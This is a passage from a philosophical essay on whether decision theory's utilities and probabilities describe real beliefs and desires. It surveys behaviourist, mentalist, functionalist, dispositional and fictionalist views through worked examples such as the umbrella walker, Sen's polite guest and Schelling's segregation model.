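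Lewis answered that our general theory of persons defines belief, desire and meaning. A set of states counts as Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a set. It uses decision theory in what Lewis called the Rationalization Principle. Of all the ways Karl could move his body at a given moment, the one that occurs should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Lewis listed five further principles. Under one of them, charity, we should credit Karl with roughly the beliefs we would have reached on his evidence, and roughly the desires we would have had in his place.

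Lewis also insisted that the theory must contain nothing beyond common sense. Belief and desire are everyone's concepts, he argued, so a theory that used specialist findings to define them would be about something else. He thought decision theory met this requirement despite its lotteries and axioms because, apart from the frills, it only works out the consequences of platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. He called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

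If Lewis was right, no laboratory result could show that belief is something other than what decision theory describes, though one could still show that the empirical claim is false. Lewis allowed that Karl might turn out to have no beliefs, and it would remain true that any beliefs he did have would more or less fit the theory. This claim depends heavily on "more or less", and Lewis gave no figure for how much misfit is too much.

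Lewis (1983) later changed the question slightly. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he says he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only being of his kind. So what Karl believes may depend partly on what the same sort of state does in other people.

Butterfill has nearly the opposite opinion about common sense, and wants decision theory to give researchers a shared understanding of belief and desire. *What Are Preferences?* considers only two other sources for that understanding, everyday psychology and philosophy, and argues that neither supplies it.

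Butterfill argues against everyday psychology by citing a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose subjects attributed intentions and characters to simple shapes moving on a screen. People also attribute thoughts and desires to their phones. A search for phrases in which someone's phone "thinks" something, such as that its owner is in another city, returned 53,400 results, and a search for phones that "want to" do something returned 278,000. Calling this loose talk would require a way to tell loose talk about minds from serious talk, which Butterfill thinks is no easier than telling things that think from things that don't.

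Philosophers haven't done better at saying what agency is. Tyler Burge holds that a paramecium, a single-celled creature, exercises agency when it swims by beating its cilia. Helen Steward denies that it can be an agent. It is hard to tell whether they disagree about one thing or are making compatible claims about two different things that they both call agency.

I find the case against everyday psychology weaker than it looks. The examples show disagreement about *what* has beliefs, not about how beliefs and desires lead to action, which is the part Lewis needed. Someone who jokes "my phone thinks I'm in Leeds, so it's showing me the weather there" is relying on the ordinary connection between belief and behaviour. Lewis and Butterfill could then both be right, with decision theory making precise a core of everyday psychology that most people already share.

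The list of sources may also be too short, because researchers can agree on an experiment that counts as evidence of a belief or a desire and use that as their common reference point. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that we need decision theory's definitions. Everyone could adopt them and understand one another perfectly, even if hardly anyone had beliefs and desires that fit the definitions.

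### The case for treating preferences as real

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that the preferences and probabilities in economic models stand for real mental states. Behaviourists, in this debate, hold that these terms only redescribe patterns of choice. Dietrich and List argue that a mentalist can accept Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that only choices should count as evidence, since a person's choices may be our only evidence of her preferences without being those preferences. But a mentalist can't accept that economic theories are about nothing more than choices.

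The main argument has three premises.

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making are committed to things that play the role of preferences or beliefs. By a commitment Dietrich and List mean something that is present in every acceptable way of making the theory true. Particle physics was committed to the Higgs boson in this sense before anyone had detected one.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
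3. Economics is a normal science.

We should therefore provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories that contain them. Dietrich and List think economists in particular will be reluctant to avoid this conclusion by rejecting their own best theories.

Dietrich and List use a version of functionalism to answer the possible objection that the theories pick out something real but not mental. Functionalism is the view that anything that plays a certain causal role is a mental state, whatever it is made of. A belief's role is to represent how things are from the agent's point of view, and a preference's role is to move her to act. Their answer requires only that playing the role is good evidence of being a belief, not that it is all there is to being one.

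The argument is valid, and its first premise is hard to dispute, because a preference-like ranking appears in nearly every theory of choice, including the psychological rivals of expected utility. But if the argument works equally well for all these theories, it supports the existence of preferences and beliefs of *some* kind and gives us no special reason to think they are the utilities and probabilities that Ramsey's method measures.

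The second premise is more doubtful. Scientists often use excellent models with parts they don't believe in. An engineer may model water as a continuous fluid although she knows it consists of molecules. Dietrich and List can correctly reply that she has independent reasons to doubt that water is continuous. But followers of Friedman will say they have independent reasons for doubt too, since nobody thinks the billiard player is doing geometry.

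The formal theory also can't show by itself that an agent has beliefs and desires. A ranking can play the role of a preference in a model even if nothing plays that role in the creature. In the game that fits the side-blotched lizards, matings take the place that preferences would have in a model of a person, but no lizard chose its throat colour because it wanted more mates. So we have to check whether something in the agent represents the world and motivates her to act.

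### The polite guest

Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show how the dispute can affect predictions, and so is not merely philosophical. A dinner guest who would take the larger of any two apples at home is offered a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small apple. She takes the medium one out of politeness. If the large apple is gone before the bowl reaches her, she takes the small one.

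Unless she is indifferent between the small and medium apples, no ranking of the apples can produce these choices. When all three are there, she takes medium, so medium must rank at least as high as small. When only small and medium are there, she takes small, so small must rank at least as high as medium. But it would be silly to call her irrational. Three hypotheses fit both choices. She may have preferences about "the biggest apple left in the bowl" as well as about sizes, she may be following a rule of manners, or she may want the other guests to think well of her.

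A strict behaviourist who has only these choices as evidence must treat the hypotheses as equivalent. For a mentalist they describe different states of mind, at most one of which may be right, so she has a reason to look for evidence that separates them. She can ask the guest, or work out where the hypotheses predict different choices. Suppose the guest is alone in the kitchen with the bowl, and nobody will ever know which apple she took. If the guest wants to be admired, she should take the large one, but if she follows the rule for its own sake, she should leave it.

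This seems to me a good argument for thinking about what moves the guest, but a weaker one for mentalism. The kitchen test involves another choice, so a behaviourist could run it too, and Gul and Pesendorfer did not object to taking ideas from psychology. But if the three hypotheses are only three ways of describing the same behaviour, the behaviourist has no particular reason to think of the test.

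Dietrich and List draw on the decision theorist Peter Wakker for the related point that a model whose inner workings match nothing real can be adequate for a fixed and limited set of phenomena. Wakker thinks that we usually hope to use our concepts in unforeseen situations as well, so he recommends models whose processes also match the real ones.

### What a preference would have to be

If preferences are states of mind, we need to know which ones. Daniel Hausman says that in economics they are subjective total comparative evaluations. A person *evaluates* options, in this sense, when she ranks them in a way that influences what she does. The ranking is *subjective* because it depends on how she sees the options. It is *comparative* because it ranks options against each other, whereas she can want something without having settled what she would give up for it. It is *total* because it covers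 everything that affects her choice except her beliefs and what she is able to do.

Hausman gets this last feature from the way economists use the word. They assume that people choose what they most prefer among the options they know they have. If preferences left out considerations such as moral commitments, someone could prefer to stay at home but visit her aunt out of duty, which would violate the assumption. To keep it, we must say that she prefers to go. Hausman accepts that ordinary speakers would put it differently. What he calls preferences therefore aren't quite what most people mean by desires, and replacing the word "desire" with "preference" is likely to lose the difference between wanting to visit one's aunt and feeling that one ought to.

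A total evaluation can be careless and can rest on ignorance or whim. Hausman thinks that ranking everything completely and transitively would take impossible feats of comparison, and that attributing such rankings to people is an idealisation, reasonable when the options are few and familiar. He also accepts that economists can leave out how people arrive at their rankings. So even if we take preferences to be thoroughly mental, we can ignore a good deal of psychology, though Hausman adds that the resulting model is poor for understanding deliberation.

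In his view, we can't identify preferences with choices. He borrows an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, but Tony prefers Vesuvio and wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, because their beliefs differ. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. For example, a voter's preference about who wins explains how she votes, although she doesn't get to choose the winner. If she had preferences only among the things she could choose, we could record which candidate she voted for, but we couldn't explain why.

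### States that produce the action

This use of decision theory has to provide explanations, and Davidson thought explanations require causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a person may have several reasons for doing something and yet act on only one of them. All of them would justify what she did, so we can't use justification to identify the reason she acted on. Davidson held that it was the one that caused her to act.

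Suppose the walker has two reasons for taking her umbrella this morning. She thinks it will rain, and she has promised to lend the umbrella to a colleague. Either reason would be enough. A forecaster can add both into the utilities and correctly predict that she will take it. But if she didn't remember the promise until she reached the office, it played no part in her taking the umbrella, and an explanation that mentions it is wrong.

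The elucidatory use therefore requires the constructs to match states that actually produce the action. One state in the walker has to rise and fall with the evidence about rain, as her probability does, and another has to reflect how much she minds getting wet. The two must together cause her to take the umbrella.

This doesn't require her to have a number in her head or do any multiplication. Dietrich and List compare a model of the mind to a physicist's model of a planet, which keeps some of the planet's structure and leaves out most of the detail. They distinguish the mind from the brain, and deny that explanations in terms of mental states must be replaced by explanations in terms of neurons. Davidson didn't even require strict laws connecting reasons with actions, since he thought reasons could be causes without such laws.

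But predicting a person's choices well isn't enough to establish what she believes and desires. If the walker takes her umbrella only because she sees the door, the beliefs and desires the theory assigns her don't correspond to anything that produced the action.

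## Preferences as dispositions, choice patterns or useful fictions

Some philosophers think the right reading of decision theory depends on what we use it for. Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that we should treat degrees of belief and utilities as psychologically real when we use the theory to describe people. When we use it to say how people ought to choose, he thinks we need the behaviourist reading, on which these numbers merely represent a person's preferences.

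But describing people includes both predicting what they will do and explaining why they do it, and only explanation clearly requires real mental states. Most positions between behaviourism and mentalism give up some claims about the mind while trying to keep some of the explanations.

### Coffee one day, tea the next

People often reject behaviourism about preferences because they want everyday explanations, such as "she drank from the mug because she wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it". In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) accepts that aim but argues that behaviourism serves it better than mentalism does.

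In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks were available on both days. He knows her well, so he can easily explain the change. She prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and believed tea would leave her less nervous.

Suppose he now tries to build a decision-theoretic model of her. If the only outcomes are "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she seems to prefer coffee on one day and tea on the next. She isn't indifferent, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had mislaid it. To make her preferences consistent, he has to include the meeting in the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he will probably also have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late and whether there is a tea drinker in the kitchen whom she wants to impress.

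The preferences in his model therefore have very detailed objects, while the desires in his everyday explanation have simple ones, such as the taste of coffee. Thoma argues that the simple desires provide the explanation. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another and, when we ask why, answers "because I preferred it". We learn almost nothing from this answer, because the new card might complete a set, help in a game or just be prettier. Replacing "it" with a full description of the card wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know which features made the child want the card and which the child merely put up with.

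We could work out a child's simpler desires from the pattern in the child's choices, without appealing to mental preferences. If the choices match those preferences, they are just as good a guide to the desires. A preference that the child acts against doesn't explain the action anyway.

Thoma also doubts that people usually have the detailed preferences. On an ordinary morning, someone half asleep thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She has no attitude to coffee-on-a-morning-without-a-meeting, though the thought of a meeting would have stopped her. She still acts intentionally and for a reason, and she may well be doing what best serves her desires on balance. A mentalist could reply that some unconscious process must weigh the pleasure of coffee against the risk of nerves. Thoma is willing to call it weighing, but she sees no reason to think it first produces a detailed preference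 when it could produce the choice directly.

This is a good argument against assuming that each preference in a model corresponds to a separate state of mind. It still allows us to use decision theory to predict choices. The theory can also help with everyday explanation, because a model can help us notice the features that affect someone's choices. But the desire for a calm meeting and the belief about tea come from outside the model. So on Thoma's view, decision theory can help us find out what people want, but it doesn't explain what a desire is.

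### Could functionalism do the same job?

Beck summarises three advantages that Thoma gives, in another paper from 2021, for treating the process behind choices as a black box. This approach keeps economics clearly separate from psychology and neuroscience. It suits economists who are sceptical about particular psychological theories. It also makes their theory more general, since they can apply it to agents who reach decisions in different ways.

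Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantages. If a preference is whatever plays a certain causal role, we can say that someone has one without knowing what plays the role or how it works. Beck also argues that functionalists could take the role from economic theory, whereas Thoma assumes they have to take it from everyday talk about desires. The coffee drinker's preference would then be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, even if she is conscious of only part of it and some of it is inactive on most days.

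He argues that this gives functionalists a better explanation too. Suppose we see her only on mornings without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we have observed, so it is an adequate summary of those choices. But it is false as a claim about the mechanism, which would lead her to choose tea before a meeting.

The contrast is less sharp than Beck suggests. Thoma's behaviourist can count what a person *would* choose as well as what she does choose, and so can also say that this utility function is wrong. Beck's example works only against someone who identifies preferences with actual choices. To separate functionalism from Thoma's view, we would need a fact about the mechanism that matters without affecting any choice the person would make.

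Beck's stronger objection concerns beliefs. Someone who eats wasabi thinking it is avocado doesn't show a preference for wasabi, so Thoma lets economists use some psychology. They should describe options to fit the agent's beliefs, and include any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. Beck asks why some perceived features affect her choice and others don't. The obvious answer is that she cares about only some of them. If so, the rule tacitly relies on information about her motives.

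Thoma could reply that we can discover which features matter by changing them and watching what the agent does. That is enough for a forecaster, but it means that even this form of behaviourism takes beliefs for granted, so we can't use it to explain what a belief is.

### Explaining a pattern across many people

A common objection to behaviourism is that preferences can't explain choices if they are only patterns in those choices. In *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, Vredenburgh (2023) replies that they sometimes can. She treats a preference as a disposition to follow a simple rule, which leads an agent to choose the same option across a certain type of context. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation.

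The model has two groups, which Vredenburgh calls dogs and cats, living on a grid. Each animal has a threshold, the smallest share of neighbours from its own group that it will accept. For example, a dog with a threshold of 0.35 and eight neighbours stays if three of them are dogs. If only two are, it moves to the nearest empty space where enough of its neighbours would be dogs. When the groups are about the same size and all the animals have the same threshold, the grid becomes segregated if the threshold is above a third and stays mixed if it is below. The groups can therefore end up living apart even though every animal would accept having three neighbours from its own group and five from the other.

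If we lower the thresholds far enough, the segregation disappears. Vredenburgh assumes that a cause is, roughly, something an outcome depends on, so she counts the thresholds among the causes of segregation. She argues that adding psychological detail wouldn't always improve the explanation. In a real town, some residents may be racists, some may feel vaguely uneasy among strangers, and others may want a mixed neighbourhood as long as enough people like them live there. If they all move at the same threshold, these differences don't affect the result.

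Vredenburgh thinks behavioural preferences can explain well in three situations. In the first, different psychological mechanisms produce the same behaviour. In the second, researchers can't separate what the agent contributes from what the environment contributes, as in some models of financial markets, where prices carry much of the information that guides traders. In the third, the environment leaves the agent little choice. A firm in a competitive market, for example, has to pursue profit to survive, whatever its directors are like. Vredenburgh also borrows Herbert Simon's example of an ant taking a complicated path home across a beach. The path is complicated because the beach is, and we can explain most of it without studying the ant's mind, provided we know where the ant is heading and that it can find its way.

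She accepts that psychology often does better at explaining a particular person's choice, because if we know someone's reasons we can also explain what they do when new options appear. This concession is important because the elucidatory use has to explain individual actions. Schelling's model can help to explain segregation, but it can't explain what it is to want neighbours like oneself, because it would produce the same pattern if somebody moved coins around a board according to the rule.

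Beck's criticism of an earlier version of Vredenburgh's defence shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea. She also chooses a gamble that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads over one that gives her tea if it lands heads. Both gambles give her nothing on tails. The independence axiom links these two preferences. If preferences are just choices, a behaviourist who wants a causal link between them has to say that one choice causes the other. We could test this by interfering with only the first choice, for example by knocking her hand onto the tea. Whatever made her want coffee would still be there, so we should expect her to choose the coffee gamble anyway. The natural explanation is that something else causes both choices.

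This suggests that when we use a person's preferences to explain how several of her choices fit together, we need to say something about what underlies those preferences. The point doesn't affect the segregation example, where the rules explain a pattern across the whole grid.

### One pattern with different causes

Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both behaviourism and mentalism, and argues that preferences are dispositions. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and people can know and use this without knowing any chemistry. When we attribute a disposition to something, we say what it will do in certain circumstances, but not what causes connect the circumstances with the behaviour. For preferences, the circumstances include the agent's beliefs, which is why Guala thinks behaviourism fails.

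The causes can also vary from one occasion to the next. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and has turned it down three times since. The first time, he remembered being ill and had a gut reaction. The second time, his stomach was calm, but he remembered what had happened and decided against it. By the third time, he avoided it out of habit, without thinking about it. Guala says Tony had the same preference throughout.

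Tony's case still involves only psychological causes. To show that preferences needn't have them, Guala compares a person buying a car with a university committee hiring a lecturer. The buyer takes the cars two at a time and picks whichever is better on at least two of three criteria. The three-member committee decides between each pair of candidates by majority vote. The table lists each ranking from best to worst.

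| Buyer's criterion | Ranking of cars | Committee member | Ranking of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | 1 | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | 2 | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | 3 | Jones, Brown, Smith |

A car buyer picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A committee picks Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown and Brown over Smith. Both choose in the same cycle, but the buyer does so because she uses a short cut to save mental effort, and the committee does so because of its voting rules. We might help the buyer by presenting the cars differently, but we would have to change the voting rules to help the committee.

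Guala adds that economists and biologists also apply the theory to households and animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for instance, are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one. He doubts that any single science of the mind will explain the preferences of crabs, committees and people. He compares preference with force in physics, an abstract notion that covers gravity and electromagnetism although each has its own theory. Guala thinks that calling all these preferences mental, as a functionalist could, would miss what economists are arguing about. Those who want more psychology in economics want to study how people reach their decisions, whereas functionalism was attractive partly because it let researchers study the mind without fully understanding the brain.

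The committee is a convincing example of a preference that human psychology alone can't explain. However, the committee and the buyer both have intransitive preferences, so neither has a utility function. Guala's dispositions therefore include more than the preferences of expected utility theory, and showing that an agent has such a disposition isn't enough to show that it has utilities.

Dispositions suit the predictive use well. Guala also gives forecasters a reason to study causes, since knowing what underlies a disposition usually helps us predict how it will operate in new situations. His account is less useful for explaining beliefs and desires. By including beliefs in the circumstances that trigger a preference, he assumes that we already understand what beliefs are, an assumption Ramsey's method was meant to avoid. And since Tony's habit counts as the same preference as his considered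 decision, knowing that he has the preference doesn't tell us whether a desire produced his action.

### What a functional role adds

A functionalist may hope to do better by requiring, in addition to a reliable pattern of behaviour, that something inside the agent plays the role of a belief and something else plays the role of a desire. Clarke argues in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* that this requirement either adds very little or adds claims that functionalists would rather not make.

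His example is a listener whose utility is 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the top card in a deck is a diamond.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Aerosmith for certain | 100 |
| Beyoncé if the card is a diamond, Aerosmith if not | 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95 |
| Aerosmith if the card is a diamond, Beyoncé if not | 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85 |
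| Beyoncé for certain | 80 |

From any set of these options, she chooses the one with the highest expected utility. If she had spent her time with Beyoncé fans, her two utilities might have been swapped, which would have reversed the order of the options.

We can describe her in two ways. An input-output description lists what she would choose in each set of circumstances, including those with different friends or options. A functionalist description adds that her circumstances affect physical states in her that play the roles of her utilities and probability, and that these states produce her choices. It doesn't specify what the states are made of or where they are.

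If the functionalist description is true, so is the matching input-output description. Clarke argues that the converse mostly holds too. A person's circumstances can affect her choices only by affecting her physical state. So we can group together all the states she would be in whenever the functionalist says that her utility for Aerosmith is 100, and call being in any of them "having a utility of 100 for Aerosmith". If we do the same for the other values, we will find states that play the required roles in anyone whose choices fit the input-output description, however her brain works.

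The functionalist will object that such a group may be completely artificial. We can sort things into solids, liquids and gases, but "a red solid or a blue liquid" doesn't seem to be a real category in the same way. Clarke agrees that we could rule out artificial groups, but then we need a rule for doing so. If the rule is easy to satisfy, functionalism adds little to the input-output description. If it is strict, for example by requiring all the states in a group to involve the same small region of the brain, functionalism depends on the kind of risky anatomical claim that functionalists wanted to avoid.

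Clarke also considers a more modest rule, that a real quantity must be able to take values other than its actual one. He thinks even this rule would commit functionalists to a strange view of voters, which he doubts is true. They would have to accept that a voter's brain could, in principle, be altered so that she ranked centrists first, neo-Nazis second and social democrats last, with free-market liberals, Stalinists and Greens in between.

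This further objection seems too strong. A thermostat's setting can change even if it can't reach a thousand degrees, and a person's utilities could likewise vary within limits. The dilemma is harder to avoid, but functionalists can make claims that could turn out to be false without saying where anything is in the brain. They could claim that a single state governs how the listener bets on the card, how surprised she is when she sees it, and how her bets change after a friend tells her that most of the deck is diamonds. Clarke describes roles much like these. He thinks his argument also applies to some of the more complicated functionalist descriptions, though he expects it to need qualifications.

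For prediction, a functionalist can choose either side of the dilemma, as long as the forecasts are right. In the elucidatory use, however, anyone who says that the listener's belief about the card helped to produce her choice is making a claim about what is inside her, and that claim could be false even if all the predictions of her choices are true.

### Useful fictions

We could avoid that risk by treating utilities and subjective probabilities as useful fictions. Unlike a behaviourist, a fictionalist can let "utility" mean a degree of wanting, as it seems to, without claiming that anyone really has such degrees. Friedman's billiard player is a fiction of this kind, and many economists already understand expected utility theory in the same way. The claim that we should also understand its psychological rivals this way is more controversial.

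One of these is prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replaced final wealth with gains and losses and allowed for people giving probabilities too much or too little weight. Behavioural economists often present it as a more realistic account of how people decide. Taken literally, it can require someone who knows that the chance of winning is 0.5 to decide as if it were 0.25. The arithmetic is also harder than in expected utility theory, and most people find even much simpler sums difficult.

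Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a much simpler procedure in 2006, the priority heuristic. To choose between two gambles in which she can only win money, a person follows these steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the best prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
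3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the better top prize.
4. If the top prizes are the same, take the gamble with the higher chance of winning it.

Suppose someone is choosing between two gambles. The first gives a 30 per cent chance of £100 and otherwise pays £5, and the second gives a 60 per cent chance of £40 and otherwise pays £8. She compares the worst outcomes first. They differ by £3, which is less than a tenth of £100, so she then compares their chances. The worst outcome has a 70 per cent chance in the first gamble and a 40 per cent chance in the second, so she takes the second, without multiplying any payoff by its probability.

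But Gigerenzer and his colleagues say that people don't use this heuristic when the average payoff of one gamble is at least twice that of the other. So she would have to work out the averages, £33.50 and £27.20, before she knew whether to use it, and the heuristic seemed to make that kind of calculation unnecessary. The heuristic also ignores any outcomes between the best and the worst, although experiments suggest that people notice them.

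Perhaps people do these calculations unconsciously. A fictionalist can reply that we have no direct evidence of this, and that fitting people's choices supports it no more than it supports an as-if model. But choices aren't the only possible evidence. Nobody is aware of matching the images from her two eyes, yet Marr and Poggio found evidence that the brain doesn't use the algorithm they had proposed for it. Researchers could look for similar evidence about decisions, for example in how long people take or what they look at first. And even if a calculation is hard to do consciously, the brain may be able to do something equivalent. So the fictionalist has a good reason not to believe that these models describe real processes just because they fit people's choices, but hasn't shown that they don't.

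A fiction can be enough for forecasting. It can also suggest hypotheses and make a puzzling pattern of choices easier to understand. But if the walker has no utilities, her desire to stay dry can't consist in a utility for staying dry, and no such utility can have caused her to take the umbrella.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson takes decision theory to describe an idealised decider, who can help us explain what real people do. Friedman's falling ball suggests how this might work. The formula for a vacuum helps explain the ball's fall because gravity really does act on it and the air makes little difference. Similarly, an ideal walker who weighs the chance of rain perfectly against the nuisance of carrying an umbrella could help explain what a real walker does, if the real walker also has a belief about rain and a wish to stay dry, and these affect her in roughly the way the theory describes.

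This supports a weaker version of the elucidatory use, in which the theory describes what beliefs and desires would do if nothing interfered with them. Real beliefs and desires would only need to fit that description approximately. This is more promising for explaining beliefs and desires than treating utilities as fictions, but it still requires real people to have the states that the theory idealises.

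## Whether choices can identify inner states

Suppose we find utilities and probabilities that fit every choice the walker makes, and every choice she would make if we offered her other options. These are enough to predict her choices, but they may not tell us what she believes, because other utilities and probabilities might fit the same choices and describe a different state of mind.

Some alternative probabilities and utilities that fit a walker's choices clearly wouldn't describe a different state of mind. The zero point and unit of her utilities are arbitrary, so we can change them freely. We can also write her probabilities as percentages, so that a confidence of 0.6 in rain becomes 60 per cent. Every expected utility is then a hundred times as large, so their order stays the same.

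### Two walkers who choose alike

Other changes to the numbers do matter. The first walker in the table gives rain a probability of 1/2. To get the second walker, we lower the probability of rain to 1/4 and double every utility in the rain. We also raise the probability of dry weather to 3/4 and multiply every utility in dry weather by 2/3.

| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 1/4 |
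| Utility of having the umbrella in the rain | 6 | 12 |
| Utility of having it in dry weather | 6 | 4 |
| Utility of being without it in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of being without it in dry weather | 10 | 6⅔ |
| Expected utility of taking it | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 5 | 5 |

The totals match because the two changes cancel out. If an outcome in the rain has a utility of u for the first walker, it adds 1/2 × u to her total and 1/4 × 2u to the second walker's, which is the same amount. An outcome in dry weather adds 1/2 × u to the first walker's total and 3/4 × 2/3 × u to the second's, which are also equal. This is true of every act, so we couldn't tell the walkers apart by offering them other gambles on the weather. But the second walker, unlike the first, thinks it will probably stay dry, and takes her umbrella because she would mind getting wet twice as much.

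We could have used almost any probabilities in place of 1/4 and 3/4. As Elliott (2026) shows in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, we only have to multiply the utilities in each state by its old probability divided by its new one, and avoid giving zero probability to any state the agent thinks possible.

Ramsey's method for measuring beliefs doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the weather makes no difference to how good the prizes are. Suppose a pencil has a utility of 0 for both walkers in any weather. A laptop has a utility of 1 for the first walker in any weather, but for the second it has a utility of 2 if it rains and 2/3 if it doesn't. If the second walker thinks the probability of rain is 1/4, then "laptop if it rains, pencil if not" and "pencil if it rains, laptop if not" each have an expected utility of 1/2, so she is indifferent between them. Using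 Ramsey's method, we would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain is as likely as not.

Savage's proof that an agent's probabilities are unique depends on a similar assumption, that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. This is reasonable for laptops, but not for ice cream, which most people enjoy more on a hot day. We could treat "ice cream on a hot day" and "ice cream on a cold day" as separate outcomes, each with a fixed utility. But Savage's theorem would then require the agent to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one that provides "ice cream on a hot day" when the day is cold.

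### Beliefs that don't add up

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a different doubt, about whether choices can show that a person's beliefs have the structure of probabilities. The original walker put the chance of rain at 0.6 and had expected utilities of 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. Zynda's alternative measure of belief multiplies each probability by nine and adds one, so it runs from 1 to 10. The walker's belief in rain becomes 6.4 and her belief in dry weather 4.6. These aren't probabilities on a larger scale, because they add up to 11, while her belief that it will either rain or stay dry is 10.

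To get her choices from these numbers, we need a new rule. For each state, we multiply the utility by the belief and then subtract the utility, before adding up the results:

Taking the umbrella: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45

Leaving it: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

These totals are nine times the original 5 and 4. Every other act's total is also multiplied by nine, so the new rule always produces the same choices as the old one.

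We might say that both measures describe the same beliefs, and that only what they have in common is real. Zynda argued that if we apply this principle to every measure that could produce the same choices, all that remains is which things the person thinks are more likely than others.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that we need more than the order of a person's degrees of confidence. Most people could decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is enormous in the first case and tiny in the second, but we can't say this if only the order is real.

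Elliott offers a way to accept Zynda's measure without giving up the sizes of the gaps. We normally measure length so that a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end make five metres. We could instead label each rod with ten to the power of its length in metres, and multiply the labels, 100 and 1,000, to get 100,000 for the pair. The longer rod would still be a metre longer than the other.

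We would also have to rewrite any law that involves length. Hooke's law makes the force needed to stretch a spring proportional to the distance stretched. An unstretched spring has a distance of 0 but a label of 1, so putting the labels into the old formula would give a force where there is none. Zynda's rule for choosing looks odd for a similar reason, since it is the expected utility rule rewritten for a different way of numbering beliefs.

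Roughly, Elliott counts two descriptions as equivalent if we can convert the beliefs in one into those in the other by a fixed rule, do the same for the utilities, and get the same preferences whichever beliefs and utilities we combine. Zynda's measure meets this condition, because 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and the utilities stay the same. The descriptions of the two walkers don't meet it, because no fixed rule converts one walker's utilities into the other's. Having the umbrella is worth 6 to the first walker in any weather, but we had to turn this 6 into 12 for rain and 4 for dry weather.

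Some theories of choice add a person's attitude to risk as a separate factor, which makes for a less clear-cut case. We could say that the walker's confidence in rain is only 0.36, but that her attitude to risk leads her to give it a weight of 0.6. If we adjust all her other beliefs in the same way, her choices stay the same. Elliott thinks this either describes a different psychology or divides what we had been calling her confidence into two parts.

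This seems the right way to decide which differences between descriptions are real. It rules out Zynda's measure as a rival to probability, but we still don't know which of the two walkers we are looking at.

### From fitting the choices to having the beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg mainly argue against the idea that representation theorems can tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. They point out that being able to represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk doesn't make it a clerk.

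Their other example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, anyone who applies the theorem to them will ascribe to him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. If we reply that nobody could be in such a state, we are assuming a connection between beliefs, desires and preferences that isn't part of the theorem.

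Meacham and Weisberg argue that every such assumption faces problems. If it is the empirical claim that people's preferences obey the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their minds, the experimental evidence is against it. We could say that the numbers are only approximately right, but other theories approximate people's choices better, and we would lose the precision that made the theorems attractive. Or we could say only that the numbers *would* describe our minds if our preferences obeyed the axioms. But we have no evidence about people like that, and someone could come to have such preferences in many ways.

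The alternative is to define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem provides. Evidence then can't refute the assumption, because it is true by definition. But if people's preferences break the axioms, they have no degrees of belief under this definition, and the term no longer refers to the inner states we wanted to identify.

This argument is convincing against anyone who relies on a theorem alone, but less so against the approximate version. Many of the theories that predict better keep beliefs and utilities and change only how the two combine, so their success isn't evidence against beliefs and utilities themselves. Meacham and Weisberg's more serious complaint is that the approximate version may tell us little that we didn't already know, such as that people usually stake more on things they are surer of.

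### A trilemma for radical interpretation

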